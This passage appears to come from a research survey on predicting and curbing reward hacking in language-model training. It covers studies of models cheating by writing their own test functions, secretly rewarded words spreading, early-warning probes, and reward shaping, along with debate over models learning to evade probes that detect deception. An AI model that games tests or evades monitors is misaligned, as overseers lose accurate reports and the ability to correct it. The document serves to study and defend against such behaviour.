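Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), an article by Jessica Li, gives the most direct comparison of how rare a behaviour is at the start with how quickly it is learned. Prime Intellect, which offers hosted reinforcement learning, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word in each 100-step run. The last column of the table shows the results expected if log-odds rise at a constant rate, chosen to match "midnight" and "forgotten".

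| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps until half the stories contain it | Steps at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 28 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |

Rarer words took longer, as the growth formula predicts, but words that started below 1% took far longer than a constant rate implies. Sampling probably explains part of the delay, because with 128 stories per step, only about one step in six would initially include a story with "Tuesday". Even so, the word had reached 47.7% by step 100, and Prime Intellect concludes that there is no safe level of rarity.

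That conclusion rests on little data. All the starting frequencies are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect counted the words in 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one. A single occurrence is consistent with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.9%, so the order of the rare words is uncertain. The puzzle experiments also show that a model can fail to learn a rare action in a short run. The two results are compatible if a rare behaviour stays rare for only a limited amount of training.

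The rest of the reward also affected the timing. In another set of runs, the model had to follow formatting rules and earned a hidden bonus for the word "silver". Half of the answers contained the word after 38, 47 and 51 steps when the score for the rules was stuck at zero or already perfect, but only after 58 and 77 steps when that score could improve gradually. Prime Intellect describes this as competition between gradients. Dividing by the standard deviation would have the same effect if the algorithm did it. When one answer in a group of 16 contains the word and all the other scores are equal, that answer's advantage would be 3.87, however small the bonus.

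Rewarding "Tuesday" also changed the frequency of nine other words by more than five percentage points. "Iron", for example, became 20 points more common, apparently because the model told a different kind of story to fit "Tuesday" in. When a behaviour is this rare, the features that accompany it have almost no correlation with reward at the start, so a forecast can miss both the behaviour and its side effects.

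### Simulating a run before it starts

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (October 2026) challenged the idea that starting frequency determines when reward hacking takes over. They cite Li's article for the connection, but found that some policies that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach the point where they cheated in half of their answers. The same policy could also reach that point at very different times if the order of prompts, the number of rollouts or the learning rate changed.

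The main experiments used programming problems. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but did not show the function, so a model could write its own version. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the model's own.

The tilt helps explain why starting frequency is not enough to predict how much a behaviour will grow here. An honest solution and a successful cheat earn the same 3.5 points, so the tilt preserves their ratio. If a policy solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and cheats successfully 0.1% of the time, even an extreme tilt leaves cheating at about 0.5%. On a problem that the policy never solves honestly, the same tilt raises cheating to nearly 100%. How soon cheating dominates therefore depends on how many problems are too hard for the model and how readily cheating spreads to the others. This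 fits the finding that putting easy problems first made cheating take over sooner than many other orders did.

SimHack simulates the process with three probabilities per prompt: an honest solution, a cheat, or anything else. It needs the starting probabilities, which Deng and colleagues estimated from 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million in all. At each simulated step, it follows the planned order of prompts, draws a group of outcomes for each, and calculates their advantages. It then updates every prompt. In simplified form, the rule is

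$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(c_t \Delta_t + b_t),$$

where $\Delta_t$ is how far the log-odds of cheating, relative to "anything else", have moved since the start, and $\eta$ follows the learning rate. The term $c_t$ amplifies or dampens the existing shift, while $b_t$ adds a new one. Both depend on the outcomes for all the prompts in the batch, so cheating on one problem can spread to another. SimHack learns the strength of these connections from a few real runs.

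For the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and used it to predict the outcomes of eight training recipes for the larger Qwen3-4B. They simulated each recipe 100 times and compared the results with ten real runs. As a baseline, they repeatedly split the real runs in half and used one half to predict the other.

| Method | Error in median onset | Loss for the early onset estimate | Rank correlation across recipes |
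|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 7.9% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 8.3% | 0.67 |

The simulation can be more accurate than real runs because the time of onset varied so much that five runs gave only a rough estimate of the median. A forecast midway between the medians of the two halves would still have an error of about 12%, half the baseline's, so SimHack is about as accurate as this test can measure. Its advantage almost disappears for the early onset estimate, the step by which a fifth of runs have been taken over. A cautious developer would care more about this estimate than about the median.

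One of the eight recipes, with a lower learning rate, produced no error for either method. This is presumably because cheating never took over, as Deng and colleagues set the onset to the last step in such cases. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. In a separate test of eight prompt orders, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. The researchers had designed and selected four of these orders using SimHack. On average, cheating took over 96.6% later with those four than with the other four.

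In SimHack's training runs, more rollouts per prompt made cheating take over sooner. These runs kept the number of prompts per step fixed, so increasing the group size from 16 to 64 raises the chance that a group contains a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of rollouts from 1.6% to 6.2%. The puzzle experiments seem to contradict this result because they kept the total number of attempts fixed, so larger groups meant fewer groups.

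The ten reference runs took about 133 hours of GPU time, less than three runs of the larger model would take, although the initial sampling adds to this. SimHack needs reference runs on the same prompts, and someone must already know about the loophole and have written a program to detect it. The main test covered one loophole and one model family. If a behaviour never appears in the initial sample, SimHack assigns it a small positive probability, and the predicted onset depends on the value chosen. Choosing one in a million instead of one in ten thousand makes the behaviour's starting log-odds 4.6 lower.

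### Early warning during training

A developer can also look for warning signs after training begins. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), Beigi, Jin and Huang (June 2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. Two other language models graded the replies. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three replies earned at least 4 out of 5.

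On average, the score passed 0.35 at step 124, about 40 steps before cheating reached a sustained rate of 25% at step 164. The researchers call the 0.35 cut-off descriptive, so this result does not test an alarm with a fixed threshold, though they found that the score also passed nearby cut-offs before cheating reached that rate.

The PRIME score also helped predict later cheating among checkpoints that would have looked alike to a developer who monitored only the current cheating rate. Among checkpoints where that rate was below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 37% if the score was high and 5% if it was low.

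This provides early warning rather than a prediction before training, because the score has to rise during the run. At a score of 0.15, about the level of an honest model, Beigi and colleagues could say only that sustained cheating was more than 60 steps away. Also, the questions only require the model to explain how a finished cheat might work, and a model that can do this might never invent the cheat itself.

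A model can also understand a cheat without using it. When the researchers switched a cheating model to the complete tests, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. After they restored the incomplete tests, cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps the first time. A low starting frequency is therefore weaker evidence that cheating will stay rare if earlier training has taught the model to cheat.

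### Making rare behaviour visible beforehand

The simplest way to find a rare behaviour is to take more samples, but a behaviour that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many. If a behaviour appears in 0.01% of answers, it takes about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A language model assigns a probability to every token, so one can calculate the probability of a specific answer directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures of finished models. They generated many requests for instructions on making dangerous substances and calculated the probability $p$ of a harmful answer to each. They took the ten highest values in a small sample and assumed that $-\log(-\log p)$ for the request most likely to get a harmful answer rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests.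 When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

An error of that size may be tolerable before training, since a factor of ten in starting frequency changes the required advantage by only 2.3. The method could also identify the prompts where a behaviour is most likely to begin. But a behaviour can take many forms, so the probability of one wording understates the probability of the behaviour. Jones and colleagues also worked with fixed models, so their results do not show how well such estimates would predict training outcomes.

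Red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave, doesn't show how common failures are, because it deliberately seeks out unusual prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by searching in stages and recording the probability of passing each one. If a tenth of random prompts pass a first level of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and a tenth of those pass a third, a random prompt has a 0.1% chance of passing all three.

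Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of excessively long or repetitive answers in this way, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, they built their prompts from random numbers, and they warn that the results do not measure how often a failure would occur in real use. A forecast of training would need the same kind of estimate for answers to the actual training prompts.

A developer who already suspects a behaviour can instruct the model to produce it or write examples by hand. The developer should then use the reward signal to score these answers as replies to the original prompt, without the instruction. This measures how much extra reward the behaviour would earn, but not how likely the policy is to produce it unprompted. In the earlier verifier audit, for example, written examples showed in advance that padding would not be penalised.

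*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) partly tests what such checks can establish. One AI judge scored the quality of each answer, and a second added 0.5 points if the answer had a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, praise of itself or a rigid format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical questions. The developer of such a reward would know that all four features earn extra points. The model could also produce them on request, succeeding 100% of the time for the words, 99% for blessings, 95% for self-praise and 66% for the format.

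The feature took over in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Features that were associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any takeover, tended to take over soonest. Self-praise was more common in poor answers and took over last on both datasets. This fits the covariance rule, because the total reward for a feature includes the difference in quality between answers with and without it.

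How often the model could produce a feature on request gave some indication of how fast the feature would spread, but not of whether it would take over. The rigid format, the hardest feature to produce, spread most slowly once it had caught on in the instruction-following data. It never caught on in the medical data, and blessings never caught on in the instruction-following data, though the model could produce a blessing almost every time it was asked. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those settings and would have needed much longer training. An audit of the reward would have flagged all eight combinations of feature and dataset, and two of those warnings would have been wrong for runs of this length.

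## What can be changed before training once a prediction is in hand?

If praise ranks high for the café adviser and the designer does not want more of it, the designer can make a smaller change than discarding the whole reward signal. Bhalla and colleagues compare four such changes, which act on the training data, the reward, the prompt and the model's internal activity.

| Intervention | What a developer would do about praise |
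|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remove preference pairs, or parts of answers, that teach the model to praise |
| Reward shaping | Subtract points from an answer for praise |
| Inoculation prompting | Ask for praise in the training prompts, then drop the request after training |
| Activation steering | Push the model's internal activity towards praise during training, then stop |

The simplest change is to filter the data. In the earlier example of 1,000 preference pairs, 60 had a compliment only in the chosen response and 40 only in the rejected one. Removing 20 of the 60 brings the average difference to zero, so the labels no longer favour compliments. But those 20 pairs might also have taught the model to warn about risks, and removing them removes that training too. A narrower version keeps the pairs but leaves the complimentary words out of the training loss. With GRPO, a developer can filter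 only the prompts beforehand, because the policy writes the answers during training.

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt so that the model learns less of it. Suppose the adviser praises one plan in ten, and a developer fine-tunes it on example answers that praise nine in ten. Ordinarily it would learn to praise more. But if every training prompt asks for praise, and the model already complies nine times out of ten, the examples contain no more praise than it would have written itself. Fine-tuning then teaches it little about praise, and without the request it should go back to praising about one plan in ten. With GRPO, the request works by reducing variation in praise among the answers. If 99% of them contain praise, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the covariance is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 when half of them do.

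Steering replaces the request with a direction in the model's internal activity, typically a difference of averages like the one that Fein and colleagues used. Adding this direction during training makes praise more likely, so again the model need not learn it. In the derivation by Bhalla and colleagues, an added instruction $P$ has the same effect as subtracting

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, P)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

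from the reward, and steering has an analogous effect. For an answer that the instruction makes ten times as likely, this is $2.3\beta$. The derivation does not guarantee that what the model learns with the instruction present will carry over unchanged once the instruction is gone.

### Subtracting a score from the reward

Reward shaping makes the subtraction explicit. If $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted feature, the new reward is

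$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The score can come from an SAE feature, from a steering direction, or from a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a trait from a model's internal activity. In the café example, let $s$ be 1 for answers that praise the plan and 0 for the others.

| Answer | Warns | Praises | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.5 |
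|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| B | no | yes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| C | yes | no | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | no | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Covariance of praise with reward* | | | +0.20 | +0.075 | 0 | −0.175 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the answer that warns (C) correctly ranks above the one that only flatters (B), but praise still has a positive covariance with reward, so training would still increase it. The covariance reaches zero at $\lambda = 0.8$, which is the original covariance divided by the variance of the praise score, 0.20/0.25. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the penalty is too large. Answer A, which both warns and praises, now scores below D, which does neither, and the policy would learn to avoid praise even when a plan deserves it.

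The penalty changes the covariance of any feature $g$ with reward by $-\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, s)$, so it also affects every feature that tends to accompany praise. The café answers with praise are 80 words longer on average, so at $\lambda = 0.8$ the covariance of length with reward drops from 23.5 to 7.5. Warnings keep their covariance of 0.15 because they are equally common with and without praise. If the adviser usually softened its warnings with a compliment, the same penalty would make warnings rarer. A developer could calculate this effect from the existing rollouts.

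For DPO, the correction goes inside the logistic function. Training then minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta + \lambda\,(s_w - s_l)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the ordinary DPO formula, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A pair therefore starts with less weight than usual if the chosen response has more of the unwanted feature, and with more weight if the rejected response does. Reversing the sign of $\lambda$ strengthens a feature instead.

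A developer can also correct the reward model internally, as Fein and colleagues did with length and hedging.

### Traits planted in the training data

Bhalla and colleagues tested the four interventions on faults they had added to the training data themselves, so that the cause was known. They chose five traits: frequent mentions of goblins, relentless cheerfulness, avoiding any position on contested questions, bureaucratic formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they had a language model rewrite about 87,000 of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, or about 5%. They also replaced 13,680 of the Dolci preference pairs, again about 5%, with pairs in which the chosen response had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. They changed the fine-tuning data as well because DPO could hardly teach a trait that the model never showed, unless they used harsher settings that damaged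 its general ability.

Llama-3.1-8B learned the traits. It mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to OLMES, a collection of standard tests mostly of logic and problem-solving. When asked to explain the disease sarcoidosis to a five-year-old, it described sneaky goblins making clumps in the lungs.

The researchers then repeated DPO on the same altered data with each intervention. Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting all reduced the traits substantially, though by different amounts for different traits. After reward shaping, for example, the clumps in the sarcoidosis answer were like tiny balls of cotton. Filtering, which here removed single words, worked better on the goblin trait, which consists of a word, than on diffuse traits such as overconfidence, which don't depend on particular words.

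These tests were easier than real cases. The researchers knew which trait they had planted, and they derived its direction from a separate set of answers written to display it. Used as a detector, that direction separated answers with the trait from neutral ones almost perfectly. By contrast, a designer who starts from a ranking has only a feature, a provisional label and some examples.

Even a successful subtraction can have side effects. In a related run with planted hedging, a user asked about a legal case in which someone had falsified doctors' testimony to get marijuana banned. The hedging model suggested a 1944 report, with many qualifiers. The model trained with reward shaping named "United States v. Dudley and Stephens", but the real Dudley and Stephens was an English case about cannibalism at sea. This is only one example, but anyone who penalises hedging should measure accuracy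 afterwards.

### Formatting and safety

The next tests used faults that came from training on the unaltered Dolci data. DPO had made Llama use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and dashes. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of these at a time and counted all five with a text search instead of an AI judge. Reward shaping and word-level filtering worked best, bringing the rates back towards their pre-DPO levels with little loss on OLMES.

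But the interventions usually affected more than their target. Penalising bold text, for example, could also reduce tables and emoji. The probes seem to have learned to detect formatted text in general, probably because answers with one kind of formatting usually contain others. SAE features were more selective but removed less of the targeted behaviour. The researchers suggest that an autoencoder may have separate features for bold text in different contexts, so penalising one leaves the others.

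The safety test aimed to restore refusals that four models had lost because of DPO. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Increasing $\lambda$ can strengthen refusal beyond what the data contain, whereas filtering can only stop the data from reinforcing compliance. The researchers dropped inoculation prompting from this test because it gave no consistent improvement, and often none at all. It had worked on the planted traits, so a method that fixes a planted fault may not fix a natural one.

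Goodfire presents the outcome as an improvement in both safety and performance, which is true relative to the models before DPO. Reward shaping kept much of ordinary DPO's gain in general ability, but not necessarily all of it. The trade-off is clearer in an experiment that used reward shaping to make a model more playful. As $\lambda$ increased, playfulness rose steadily and the OLMES score fell roughly linearly. A developer therefore has to measure both to choose $\lambda$.

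### Invented links and flattery about physics

The interventions did worst on the four narrow behaviours, such as the fan fiction, found using the prompt-first view. Bhalla and colleagues report the best of their methods for each behaviour, which makes the results look somewhat better. On average, the best method reduced each of the four, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and the model still invented more links than it had before DPO.

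The researchers attribute this to the behaviours combining several concepts. A direction for flattery covers flattery on every subject, but Dolci contained hardly any clear examples outside physics. When they applied reward shaping to sycophancy in general, even a very large $\lambda$ only brought sycophancy back to about its level before DPO, and OLMES scores began to fall. In the formula, if $s$ hardly differs between the chosen and rejected responses, $\lambda(s_w - s_l)$ is close to zero for most pairs, and raising $\lambda$ mainly amplifies errors in the score.

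To fix the links, Goodfire expects to need other remedies, such as rewriting the data that causes them or training with a reward for accuracy. It says it needs more powerful techniques for physics flattery.

### Does training against a measure ruin it?

Several of these interventions use interpretability tools that researchers also rely on to inspect finished models. Critics object that a model will learn to evade any measure it is trained against. If a developer penalises whatever a probe identifies as deception, training favours any change that lowers the probe's reading, whether the model stops deceiving or deceives in a way the probe does not detect. In the second case, the model still deceives and the probe can no longer reveal it. Some critics also value the present practice of training first and inspecting afterwards, because it gives some assurance that nobody has optimised the model's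 internal activity to look good.

Goodfire's February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, concedes part of this. It accepts that a model trained by sending gradients back through a probe will learn to evade the probe, and that deleting an unwanted direction from each gradient eventually fails because the model learns another way to express the same concept. The essay argues that better methods determine what a piece of data would teach the model and change that, instead of blocking one way of learning it. Goodfire calls this "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. The essay says that suitable algorithms exist but does not describe one in enough detail for outsiders to judge the claim.

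The risk depends on how a developer uses the measure. Editing the data once puts little pressure on the model to evade the measure, because the developer applies it to fixed texts before training and nothing the model does later can change the result. But filtering can leave in examples that the measure misses. Suppose 100 preference pairs reinforce flattery and a detector recognises 80 of them. Filtering removes those 80 and leaves 20 that reinforce the kind of flattery the detector misses. If the same detector then finds no flattery in the trained model, that is weak evidence that there is none.

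Putting the measure inside the reward is riskier when the policy writes its own answers. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the penalty cancels the 0.8 points that a compliment earns, but only if the detector recognises the compliment. By the covariance rule, training will strengthen undetected compliments if the policy already produces them occasionally, even if it has no intention to deceive. Computing the score with a frozen copy of the starting model prevents the policy from lowering the score by changing its own internal activity, but not from finding words that the frozen copy misreads.

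*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), another Goodfire study, provides the best evidence that such a reward can work. It used probes to reduce false factual claims by Google's Gemma-3-12B. Two probes located claims that were probably false. The policy then had to maintain, retract or correct each one, and two further probes scored its retractions and corrections. These reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model. They were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, and cost about a ninetieth as much to use as Gemini.

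After 360 training steps, the complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The trained policy alone made 10% fewer. Most of the reduction came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it. The model became more careful after seeing them, which accounted for another 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. The 58% figure also relied on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

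The probes kept working during training, which is the result that matters for the dispute. Gemini judged more of the policy's corrections and retractions successful as training went on, so the reward did not rise just because the policy was fooling the probes. The reward probes selected about equally good corrections whether they read the frozen model's activity or the trained policy's. The policy also had not learned to avoid errors by saying less, since it averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training. However, the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so both could make the same mistakes, although the researchers audited some results by hand. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimization might lead the policy to evade the probes.

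The task in *Features as Rewards* may also have offered little incentive to evade. The other parts of the reward checked only whether a correction was readable and relevant, and neither check gave extra points for false claims. But if a developer subtracts a flattery score from a reward based on users' approval, the rest of the reward still favours flattery. The paper does not test this case, which is closer to the one that worries the critics.

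The safety experiments by Bhalla and colleagues give the critics some support. The researchers tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model's activity while it trained on the chosen responses, many of which complied with harmful requests. After training, steering in the same direction affected refusals less than before. A direction recomputed from the trained model was also weaker than normal, but by a smaller margin. The researchers suspect the model had learned to work around the intervention, since the data still rewarded compliance. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses, which often were refusals, worked better and left the direction more usable. This fits Goodfire's claim that a method's structure matters, but it also shows that an interpretability tool can lose some of its power after one ordinary training run.

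In an essay, Goodfire proposes using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, to shape training, and slower, more flexible tools to inspect the result. Goodfire calls such solutions hypothetical and notes that tools with shared assumptions may fail together. Until someone tests the idea, the safer choice is to use one measure to guide edits to the data or the reward and keep at least one unrelated measure out of training.

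### Checking the change before the full run

A changed reward needs a forecast of its own, and most of the work is already done. The starting policy has not changed, so the old rollouts are still valid. The developer scores them with $r'$, recomputes the advantages and ranks the features again. For the café answers with $\lambda = 0.8$, the result is:

| Feature | Correlation with old reward | Correlation with new reward |
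|---|---|---|
| Warns about the lack of trade | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Words | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Praises the plan | 0.80 | 0 |

The new ranking confirms that warnings now have the strongest link to reward, and it predicts that answers will still get longer. The zero for praise is less informative, because the developer chose $\lambda$ to make it zero, using the same score that now measures praise. An AI judge or a human reader should label praise independently. If their labels still correlate with the new reward, the score is missing some of the praise.

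The successful forecasts by Wang, Zhang and colleagues for altered reward models support this step. After filtering preference data, the developer recomputes the differences over the remaining pairs. Inoculation prompting and steering are harder to check in advance, because new rollouts with the instruction or steering in place show what the reward will favour during training, but not how the model will behave once the developer removes it.

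Answering that question requires a short training run, which is also worth doing for the other interventions. The developer trains one copy of the policy on the old reward and another on the new one, for perhaps 50 steps with the same prompts and settings. The developer then measures the main features in both copies without any added instruction or steering. With 2,000 independent answers from each copy, the difference between two rates near one half has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a shift of four points is unlikely to be sampling noise. If praise rises under the new reward despite a correlation of zero, either the score misses some forms of praise or other changes in the model are indirectly increasing praise. Reading the answers whose probability rose most may show which.

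The short run should include a test of general ability, since the ranking cannot detect a decline in it. The ranking will also miss behaviours that spread late, as those with hidden bonuses did in the experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, so the developer should repeat it at later checkpoints. Goodfire plans a similar check that would predict what a model will learn from rewritten data before anyone trains on it, but has not yet reported results.
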